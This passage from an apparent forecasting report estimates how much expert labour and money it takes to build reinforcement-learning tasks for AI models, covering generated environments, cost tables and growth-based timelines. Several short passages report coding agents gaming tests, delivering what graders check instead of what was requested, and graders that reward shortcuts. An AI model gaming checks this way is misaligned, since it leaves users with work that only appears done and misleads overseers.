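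Better models also reduce the number of people who can contribute. In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025), Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, describes a project in which 100 experts looked for mistakes by an AI agent. All of them could make it fail at first, but only 20 could six months later. After Mercor gave the agent more tools and moved to tasks that would take a person over ten hours, all 100 could contribute again. Foody has an interest in showing that developers will keep needing experts, but his example suggests that a supplier can keep its workforce useful only by making the tasks longer, and longer tasks take more labour to write and more time to check.

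## Allowing for cheaper ways to make tasks

The base case takes 18,600 expert labour-years, assuming that people make the tasks one at a time and that each hour of task-time takes five hours of labour. Developers can avoid some of this work by using existing software as a grader, having language models write the environments, or starting from records of past work. These methods save a lot of building time, but much less of the time experts spend checking that a task is sound.

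### Rebuilding existing software

Barnett and colleagues expect much of the material for large-scale RL to come from what they call replication training. The developer picks an existing program and asks the model to write another that behaves exactly the same way. If the program encrypts files, the grader can run the original and the copy with the same file and password and check that the results match. They suggest starting with small command-line tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

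Developers have a lot of software to copy, just as they had a lot of text for pretraining. They can also get as many test answers as they want from a working program by running it on new inputs and recording the results, whereas a finished legal memo answers only one question.

The tasks can be very long, too. If copying a program takes a skilled engineer a month, copying about 45,000 programs would provide as much task-time as the base case. But all that practice would be in software development, so the other occupations would still need their own tasks.

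Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing good tests takes substantial engineering effort. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave that job to coding agents. They started with 30,459 candidate repositories and ended up with 1,648 environments. For each one, agents compiled the original program and wrote tests for it. Automatic checks then caught tests that the original failed, that gave different results on different runs, or that a dummy program could pass. The average environment has 404 tests, which cover 73% of the program, so a model could leave out some features and still get full marks.

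*Building to the Test* (2026) examined this risk by having agents reproduce a library of interface components, with 222 tests of its behaviour. It found, in the words of its subtitle, that "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested". The developer also has to stop the model from using the original as its answer. *ProgramBench* (2026), a test of the same skill, lets models run the original program but bars them from downloading its source code or writing a short script that passes every request to the original.

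Yang and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights to imitate another model's successful attempts in their environments. On *ProgramBench*, the share of tests it passed rose from 34.9% to 42.8%, but the share of programs on which it passed at least 95% of the tests fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. A workflow with separate sessions for analysis, coding and review helped much more, raising the share of tests passed to 55.7% for the original model and 56.3% for the trained one. With that workflow, training added only 0.6 points. RL in the same environments might do better than imitation.

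The two largest groups of programs in ProgramGym are developer tools and command-line or system utilities. Barnett and colleagues concede that exact copying is rare in everyday software engineering, and they don't expect it to teach management. In an office equivalent, a model might have to reproduce a company's finished accounts from its invoices and bank statements. But accountants can make different, equally acceptable choices, so a grader that accepted only an exact match would reject good work.

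### Environments written by language models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how an agent built 1,827 environments for general tool use. In one task, the model plans a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the limit on other spending depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions is hard, but a short program can check whether a plan does. The agent collected travel data from the web, wrote tools for searching it, and wrote a simple task with a solution and a grader. It then made the task harder in steps, rewriting the solution and grader each time.

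DeepSeek kept 4,417 of these tasks, dropping any that its model never solved in 100 attempts. RL on them alone improved the model's results on three tests of tool use, while RL on only coding and search tasks did not. This small set of generated tasks helped, but DeepSeek chose tasks that were easy to check, and much office work isn't easy to check. Its full set of agent tasks, including coding and search, had about 85,000 tasks, or 8% of the base case.

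DeepSeek gives no costs. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, puts the cost of a generated environment at about $4 and concludes that cost is no longer the bottleneck. The figure comes from *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which reports an average of $4.12 over 100 attempts. Of those, 65 passed every check, so each working environment cost $6.34. The researchers selected 36 of the 65, containing 358 levels in all, which brings the cost to about $11 for each environment in the final set.

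The $4 environments are small text worlds with about six possible actions and 470 lines of code each. In some, poison restores health and water reduces it, so a model has to learn the rules by trial and error. The researchers mostly used the environments to compare ways of improving an agent's prompts and code, and their results don't show that RL in these environments makes a model better at a job. When people reviewed and edited the themes beforehand, 80% of the environments passed the checks, compared with 60% otherwise.

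Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, give a fuller account of the costs for coding. They started with about 572,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public projects, and agents turned 45,320 of them into working environments at $19.66 each. Many were useless for training. In one, the test accepted the first seven characters of an identifier, although the instruction required checking all of it. In another, the instruction named the file to edit and the text to change. The researchers spent another $576,000 on trial attempts and filtering, which left about 9,000 environments. Dividing the total cost by 9,000 gives $163 per environment, more than eight times the initial figure.

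At $163 per task, the base case would cost $173 million, about a sixth of the total at $1,000 per task. The price is this low because programmers had already described the problem and written a solution. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to reuse existing code: a program inserts bugs and writes matching bug reports. Few other occupations publish so much finished, testable work.

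The table also includes *Agent World Model*, which started from 100 scenario names written by people, and *GUI-GENESIS*.

| Project | Environments | Tasks | Cost per environment | Share surviving checks | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general tasks | 1,827 | 4,417 | Not given | Not given | Better results on three tool-use tests |
| *AutoEnv* | 36 | 358 | $4.12 per attempt | 65% | No RL result |
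| Fu and colleagues | About 9,000 | About 9,000 | $163 after filtering | 20% of those built | 62% on a coding test, against 50% with an older training set |
| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 | 10,000 | Not given | Over 85% worked first time | 54% to 66% on a tool-use test, using about half the environments |
| *GUI-GENESIS* | 1,118 | 1,118 | $0.27 | 83% | Steady improvement on similar generated apps |
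| Yang and colleagues | 1,648 | 1,648 | 83 million tokens | 5% of candidate repositories | 35% to 43% of tests passed |

The survival rates measure different things. GUI-GENESIS kept the 17% of environments that failed its own check, and a first-time success in Agent World Model means only that the code worked.

Some task sets are even larger. *SynthTools* (2025) offers 79,925 tasks in 6,800 environments, and *CrossEnv* (2026) reports 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments, using about 4,000 tokens to construct each one. That token count doesn't include turning candidates into finished tasks or deciding which to accept. In *Tev* (2026), coding agents write a generator once and the researchers review it. The generator then produces each new environment in about 30 seconds of computing time, without using a language model. Developers can clearly make a million tasks this way, but these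 may be variations on a few thousand tasks.

### Tasks from records of real work

Suppose a company records a bookkeeper closing the month's accounts. The recording shows which documents she opened, what she typed and the figures she ended with. To turn this into an RL task, a developer also needs the files as they were before she started, a copy of the software that can be reset to that state for every rollout, and a grader that accepts other correct ways of doing the work. Programmers usually have the starting files and resettable software already, because their tools save every earlier version of the code. Many projects also have tests that can help with grading.

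*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek fills these gaps. The company encourages its employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their routine work and, if they choose, to send back records of what happened. Its pipeline builds imitation tools with the same inputs, outputs and restrictions as the business software in those records. It then recreates situations in which the model failed, so the model can practise them repeatedly.

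For coding, the pipeline selects sessions that were complex or went badly. One agent checks that the project can run in isolation, chooses a starting point and decides what a solution should achieve. Another prepares the files and tests and removes any traces of the answer. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts and looks for errors and ways to cheat. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and the process repeats.

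Such records show what people ask for, which is hard to invent. But they cover only the work that DeepSeek's staff and partners do and are willing to share, and the company doesn't report how many tasks it obtained or how much human time they took. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a version for the semiconductor industry, in which experts review real work scenarios and a pipeline builds environments and multi-step tasks from them. Reviewing one scenario can then contribute to many tasks, though somebody who knows the industry still has to supply the scenarios.

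### Why the savings may be smaller

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would increasingly move away from cheap generated tasks, because these give a weaker training signal and lack variety. DeepSeek has instead moved toward generated tasks. In its 2026 report, the company says it left its training algorithms largely unchanged and credits improvements in generated data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". The report includes no experiment that separates the effect of the tasks from that of a new base model or more RL compute, so the claim is hard to check.

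Whether a cheap task wastes money depends on what it replaces. Suppose each task uses $2,400 of compute, as in Erdil and colleagues' forecast. A generated task priced at $163 then costs $2,563 in total, and if only 45% are sound, as in the SWE-Gym audit, each sound task costs about $5,700. If a supplier charges $1,000 per task and 90% are sound, each sound task costs about $3,800, so the supplier's tasks are the better buy. But the estimated price of a seven-hour task written from scratch was $5,250. If 90% of those were sound, each sound task would cost $8,500 including compute. Generated tasks would then be a much better buy, if they teach the model as much.

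Erdil and colleagues doubt that they do, and some people who build generated environments share the concern about variety. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer, concludes that the diversity of environments matters more than the volume of data. It includes only six generated environments, among them an email program and a calendar, filled with realistic data. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* adds evidence on quality, finding that models trained in verified generated websites did better elsewhere than models trained in unverified ones. Verification took an average of 18 minutes of computing time per environment, so some of the checking can be cheap.

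Automation can also replace labour with a lot of computing. Each ProgramGym environment took 83 million tokens, so at that rate 1.06 million environments would take 88 trillion. With the model size from the compute-based central case and 2 FLOP per weight for each token, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost half as much as training on the whole base case. The true figure would probably be much lower, because agents reread the same text many times and developers can store the results of processing it. Most office tasks also need fewer tests than an entire program.

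Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He expects the benefit to arrive gradually, because models will be able to help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones mostly by themselves. He also thinks such help already contributes to the existing trend in AI progress. In 2025, he guessed that human engineers took a few days to build a good new class of environments, and that models might be able to do this reliably in about three years.

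The evidence since then mostly fits a gradual improvement. In late 2025, DeepSeek's agents were already writing environments for trip planning. By September 2026, the company was training its model to construct tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness, but still called this ability "far from perfect". Mercor's growing revenue shows that demand for experts hasn't collapsed, though developers may be buying more tasks as each one gets cheaper.

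Automation can still lower the labour in the base case, which starts from tasks made by hand, despite Greenblatt's point about the trend. But his point does mean we shouldn't apply the full saving to today's prices, because suppliers probably use models already. The calculation below therefore starts from hours of work.

### The labour estimate with cheaper building

The base case assumes that making a seven-hour task takes 35 hours of labour. If a reviewer checks four tasks a day, as assumed earlier, about two of those hours go on checking and 33 on building. The first row of the table shows the base case, the next two reduce only the building time, and the last two reduce the checking time as well. All the figures are illustrative.

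| | Building hours per task | Checking hours per task | Expert labour-years | Share spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 33 | 2 | 18,600 | 6% |
| Building cut by 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 2,800 | 38% |
| Building cut by 100 | 0.33 | 2 | 1,240 | 86% |
| All labour cut by 10 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1,860 | 6% |
| All labour cut by 100 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 190 | 6% |

Building time could conceivably fall a hundredfold. If engineers spent three days on a task generator for each of the 10,640 O*NET statements, and each generator produced 100 tasks, the work would take only about 130 labour-years. But the base case assumes that the 100 tasks for each statement are varied, and a generator's tasks might not vary enough. A generator for adjusting journal entries might change the company, dates and amounts every time but never produce a merger between two firms with different currencies.

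If reviewers still spend two hours on each task, the total can't fall below about 1,060 labour-years, however quickly the tasks are built. The last row falls below this limit because it allows only 72 seconds to check a task that represents a day's work. In that time a reviewer could see whether the instruction makes sense, but would hardly have time to notice that a grader rejects a legitimate accounting treatment.

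Developers could instead have an expert check one task in ten properly, which lowers the average checking time to 0.2 hours per task. With building time cut by a factor of 100, the total would then be about 280 labour-years. Checking a sample works best when tasks share a grader. In Fara-1.5's generated environments, for example, a program can grade a calendar task by checking the database to see whether the meeting has moved, so an expert who approves that rule has covered many tasks. Sampling works less well when each task has its own list of criteria, because developers can estimate how many graders are wrong but can't identify the faulty ones outside the sample.

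The saving is also unlikely to apply to every occupation. If developers could cut building time by a factor of 100 only for the roughly 4,500 statements that score highest on the RL Feasibility Index, and still had to make the other tasks by hand, the total would fall from 18,600 labour-years to about 11,300, a reduction of 40%. Experts would spend about 95% of that time on the remaining statements, such as negotiating with a client or deciding a company's strategy, where automatic checks are hardest to write.

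## Turning a volume into a date

The base case costs about $1.1 billion at $1,000 per task, or $5.6 billion if experts write every seven-hour task from scratch. How soon a developer could buy that much depends on its yearly spending and on how fast that spending grows. Let S be spending in the first year, g the factor by which spending grows each year, and V the total bill. Then

years needed = ln(1 + V × (g − 1) / S) / ln g

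where ln is the natural logarithm. If spending doesn't grow, the answer is simply V / S. The table starts from $1 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic reportedly discussed in September 2025. The results are illustrative and give the years needed to reach each total.

| Growth in yearly spending | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
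| Triples for three years, then grows 1.5 times a year | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| Grows 1.5 times a year | 4.4 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If spending triples every year, a bill ten times as large takes only about two years longer to pay. An error in the growth rate can delay the date by more than that. If spending grows by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of three, a $100 billion bill takes almost five years longer to pay.

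The transfer factor in this calculation ranges from 0.1 to 100. At $5,250 per task, the total cost is therefore between $560 million and $560 billion. This thousandfold range narrows when converted to time. If spending triples every year, it would cover the cost in less than one year at the low end and 6.4 years at the high end. If spending grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the high end is 13.9 years.

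If the first year began in September 2025 and spending tripled every year, the totals in the table would reach $10 billion in 2028, $100 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion in 2032. If spending grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead, they would reach those amounts in 2030, 2035 and about 2041. By these dates the developer would have bought the tasks, but it would still have to train a model on them, and employers would have to adopt the model.

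Nobody publishes the growth rate of spending on tasks. Mercor's revenue grew by 70% in the year to mid-2026, while Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If task spending grew like Mercor's revenue, spending $100 billion would take 8.0 years. If it grew like Anthropic's computing spending, it would take 4.1 years. Neither is a close match, since Mercor also sells other work and some developers now make tasks themselves.

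### What could slow the growth

Revenue is one limit on task spending. Greenblatt thought a developer might spend 5% of its budget on environments, so $1 billion of tasks implies a budget of $20 billion. If the budget grew by half each year while task spending tripled, the share spent on tasks would double each year and reach 100% after 4.3 years. By then, the developer would have spent about $57 billion on tasks in total.

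Budgets may grow much faster than that for a while. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate coding and AI research, put frontier companies' revenue at around $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, task spending could triple in a year and still shrink as a share of revenue. But if the trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031. The forecasters give this extrapolation some weight, while noting that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

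The developer could run out of experts before it runs out of money. By the fifth year of tripling, it would be spending $81 billion a year. If two-thirds went to contractors at $100 an hour, as assumed earlier, that would pay for 270,000 working years, compared with about 15,000 at the four large suppliers combined. In the seventh year, the same share would pay for 2.4 million. The developer would also need more reviewers for quality control. At $1,000 per task, the fifth year's spending would buy 81 million tasks, and checking them would take 81,000 experts a year if each reviewed four a day.

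A shortage of experts would probably show up first as higher prices. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert makes a related argument that each further task is becoming more expensive for AI to solve. The formula uses growth in spending divided by growth in the price of a task. If spending triples and prices rise by half each year, the number of tasks bought doubles each year, and buying tasks worth $100 billion at today's prices takes 6.7 years instead of 4.8. If automation halves prices each year instead, it takes 3.5 years.

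Computing power looks like a looser limit, provided it keeps growing. $100 billion buys 100 million seven-hour tasks at $1,000 each. Training on them would take about six times the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the compute-based estimate, an increase that would take 1.3 years if computing power grew fourfold a year. AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth in inputs will slow soon because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy. A slowdown would limit both the tasks a developer could train on and the revenue it could use to buy them.

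Wear matters most when spending grows slowly. If half the tasks in use wear out each year, a developer whose spending triples annually would need 5.3 years to accumulate $100 billion worth of useful tasks, only half a year longer than without wear. If spending grew by 50% a year, it would need 12.1 years instead of 9.7. With a constant $1 billion a year, it could never have more than about $1.4 billion worth, because replacing worn-out tasks would use up the whole budget. Like the earlier wear estimates, these figures are too pessimistic for a fixed standard of competence.

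### Does building tasks by hand mean a long wait?

Some people see the amount of handmade training material as a sign that broad automation is far off. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who moved slightly towards longer timelines for this reason. One side of the 2025 online exchange reasoned the same way, arguing that the need for so much handmade material suggests models lack a basic ability to learn.

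The spending calculation gives little support to that side's claim that covering every skill would be very expensive and slow, unless transfer is very weak or spending grows slowly. A large developer could easily afford $5.6 billion. But the calculation doesn't address Millidge's main point, because a company could afford to teach a model hundreds of occupations and the model could still learn the next one badly.

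The other side of the exchange thought that adding one skill after another could automate most jobs within about a decade. Cost alone wouldn't rule this out. Spending that starts at $1 billion and grows 50% a year totals $113 billion over ten years, enough for 20 times as many tasks as the base case at $5,250 each. That would cover a transfer factor of 10, but not 100.

The forecast is weaker where it assumes that developers can turn most jobs into tasks. Another participant expected models to complete 80% of tasks lasting one to three months by 2030, but doubted that this would replace managers, or perhaps even most ordinary workers, because of the argument that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. If that is right, the developer could finish buying tasks on schedule and employers could still need their staff.

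Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* warns against double counting. He thinks better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so extrapolating that progress already assumes that environments will keep improving. Moving the forecast date earlier because companies are buying more tasks would count that improvement twice.

Greenblatt argues that the people and money for better environments would come from other work that was nearly as useful. Progress would therefore speed up well beyond the trend only if environments were a much better investment than the work they displaced, and he saw little public evidence that they were. This is his reply to the objection that companies had hardly begun to buy good environments in 2025, so most of the benefit was still to come.

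This also limits how much a shortage of tasks would hurt. If task spending stopped tripling, companies could move money back into other research, and progress would slow by less than the drop in task purchases suggests. It would probably still slow somewhat. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project thinks the quick progress since 2024 may come largely from the rapid expansion of RL, which can't continue at the same pace once RL takes up most of the computing used for training.

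Patel sees a contradiction in expecting human-like AI soon while praising efforts to train models on office software. Either models will soon learn to use such software on the job, which makes the training pointless, or they won't, in which case human-like AI isn't close. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. He takes the companies' spending as a hint that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

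This is too strong a conclusion to draw from the spending. A company that expected models to learn on the job in three years could still profit from one that handles spreadsheets now, and use the money to pay for research. Patel grants that teaching common tools once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn them separately, but he replies that most jobs also require a lot of knowledge specific to one company. That is a good argument against covering jobs completely in advance, but it doesn't show that buying tasks is a mistake in the meantime.

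His question about what a trillion dollars of environments would achieve is a better test of the approach. At $5,250 per task, a trillion dollars buys 190 million tasks. That is about 180 times the base case and more than is required even with a transfer factor of 100. If a model trained on all of them still couldn't build a business or run a campaign, the cause would be something other than a lack of tasks, and no growth rate in the table would give a date for that kind of work.

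Patel also cites Ord's estimate that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. That would take ten years if compute grew fourfold a year. Ord inferred the figure from a few of OpenAI's charts, and better tasks could change it, so it's weak evidence for any particular date. But it shows how the volume of tasks could grow on schedule while the benefit came much later.

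### Covering AI research first

The size of the full bill would matter much less if developers had to cover only one occupation, AI research, and automated researchers then found a better way for models to learn everything else. Forethought makes the most detailed case for this. Its argument needs each of the following steps to work:

1. Developers gather enough data to automate AI research with roughly today's methods.
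2. The automated researchers improve AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware, a process called a software intelligence explosion.
3. They find learning methods that need no more examples of a job than a person does.
4. Those methods, though developed on digital tasks, also work for ordinary jobs.
5. Companies let AI developers learn from records of how their staff work.

Developers have an advantage in the first step because the work happens in their own offices. They can see where a model fails, ask a colleague how to do the work properly and build a task from the answer, but Forethought concedes that a lack of data could still significantly delay this step. Code is plentiful, but much less material shows good research judgement, such as dropping an experiment early because the first results look odd. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may need data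 for most parts of the research process.

Covering even one occupation might not be cheap. The base case averages about 1,200 tasks per occupation. Suppose AI research needs ten times as many, each a month long. At the same cost per hour of task-time, each task would cost about $120,000 and the whole set $1.4 billion. With a hundred times as many tasks as the base case average, the set would cost $14 billion, well above the $5.6 billion for all occupations in the base case. Both figures are illustrative, but they show that starting with AI research saves money only if research doesn't require a huge number of long tasks.

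Kokotajlo thinks much larger versions of current systems could plausibly automate all or nearly all AI research if they were trained on environments that are orders of magnitude more diverse, including many with tasks that are orders of magnitude longer. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expects developers to have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work by the time they automate AI research. In that case, developers would spend most of the money before they could use automated AI research as a shortcut.

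For the second step, Forethought expects two slowdowns. Today's models know current methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. A method that an AI invents will have no such material, so later models may understand it poorly until developers generate some. Data quality will also become harder to improve once models surpass the experts who now write examples and tasks. Forethought argues that these slowdowns affect every later step about equally, so each step takes longer but progress can still accelerate. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion.

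One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the process may not accelerate at all until models learn about as efficiently as people. Good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and a researcher who needs thousands of examples of each new idea will always be behind. If so, the argument is partly circular, because automated research is supposed to produce efficient learning and may also depend on it. Forethought answers that AI researchers can make up for poor learning with speed and numbers. That seems plausible for running and checking experiments, but less so for deciding which are worth running.

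Patel makes a similar objection more bluntly. He finds it very implausible that automated AI researchers without the basic learning abilities of a child will solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. It is possible in principle, since people have often built machines with abilities they lack, so the disagreement is mainly about how long it would take. Forethought's Tom Davidson expects quick progress partly because human brains show that efficient learning is possible, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. But the existence of brains is little evidence of how long it will take to find a comparable method. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of automated researchers could face delays, because there are limits to how much research they can do in parallel.

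The third and fourth steps are better supported than they may appear. Forethought argues that learning methods carry over to new tasks much better than a trained model's skills do. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained to play chess can't play Go. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images and sound. A developer could test the claim cheaply by taking a method that worked for coding and maths and using it to train a model to use accounting software. The result would be good evidence before anyone tried the method in a workplace.

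The last step depends on whether other companies will share their knowledge. Forethought notes that AI suppliers now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. A firm whose profits depend on its knowledge of specialist insurance has little reason to share that knowledge with a system its competitors can also use. The developer could offer the firm more than its expected future profits, or train a version of the model that only this firm may use. Forethought expects such deals, along with competition, to let AI learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. That timeline seems optimistic for hospitals, courts and public agencies, which may have no competitors to force a decision and where the law may restrict what staff can share.

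### Learning on the job

The second way to avoid needing the full volume of task data and environments is to release models once they are passable at a job and let them keep learning as they work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week, receives a thumbs up or down, and passes on what it learned to the base model everyone else uses.

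A thousand agents working without a break for a year would accumulate 1,000 years of experience, more than the 850 continuous years of task-time in the base case. But in a real workplace, a model can't attempt the same job 64 times from the same starting point, as it does in RL. The developer would have to either get the model to learn more from each hour of experience or find a way to repeat that experience.

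Patel describes two methods that might help. The first, on-policy self-distillation, trains a model to respond as it would with the whole session still in its context. If an agent discovers during the week that large payments need two managers' approval, then after this training it would ask for both approvals even without the week's records. The method needs no grader and provides a training signal at every token. However, it requires that the model learned the right thing during the session. If the agent misunderstood the approval rule, training would make the mistake permanent.

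In the second method, which Patel calls dreaming, the model builds a simulation of what it has seen and practises there. He compares this to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. Because of this extra practice, it would probably beat a human novice after both had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Patel considers the idea very speculative. If it worked, models would be building their own RL tasks for each employer, and spending would shift from experts' wages to computing.

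Today's systems are a long way from either. Patel's example of successful learning after release is Cursor's code-completion tool, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day. It learns one thing from all of them, namely which suggestions programmers accept. He knows of no model that learns different things for different users this way, because one user produces too little data for current training methods. The promise never to train on customers' data is also an obstacle. If each employer's model has to learn separately, employers will have to supervise their models for months while they learn local differences.

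More copies may also bring diminishing returns. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand much less, since most clients' problems resemble earlier ones. He therefore expects no single company to pull far ahead, and thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years after the first products appear.

How much money on-the-job learning could save developers depends on how fast task spending grows. If spending triples annually from September 2025, a developer will have spent $100 billion by mid-2030, probably before models learn on the job as well as people do. Developers may already have paid for the planned practice when they do. If spending grows 1.5-fold each year, a developer will have spent only about $15 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the spending needed to reach the larger totals would still lie ahead,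 and on-the-job learning could make much of that practice unnecessary.

### Task data in published forecasts

Formal forecasts of AI progress mostly leave out the supply of tasks. The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts for growth in computing, research staff and the help AI gives researchers. It has no separate term for data, which amounts to assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, corrected for this by judgement, moving his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for possible model errors and data shortages. He guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines only "a bit", at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on.

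The model's first milestone is the automation of coding. Coding tasks are unusually easy to make, so a small correction may be right for that milestone but too small for most other jobs. In its first update of 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. These shifts happened within about three months and are nearly as large as the two-year shift that a tenfold error in task volume would cause if spending triples every year.

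Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. It calculates the share of work AI can automate from the computing used to train and run it, then feeds the extra output back into investment. It places all work on a single scale of difficulty, so a bookkeeper's job and an electrician's differ only in how much computing it takes to automate them. The model has no term for data, which the paper lists as a limitation. Its timelines could therefore be too optimistic where data is scarce or poor, according to the paper, especially for work that requires physical experience. It suggests adding data requirements in future versions.

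A crude way to account for task purchases is to calculate one date for computing and another for buying the tasks, then take the later one. According to AI Futures Project, *GATE*'s median settings give 2034 for AI that can do almost everything people do. If that requires $100 billion of tasks and spending triples every year from September 2025, the tasks are ready in 2030 and the date remains 2034. If spending grows by a factor of 1.5 each year instead, the tasks are ready in 2035, a delay of about one year. If the tasks cost $1 trillion, the delay at this slower growth rate is about seven years. These delays are probably too long, because a developer short of tasks can use extra computing to get more out of the ones it has.
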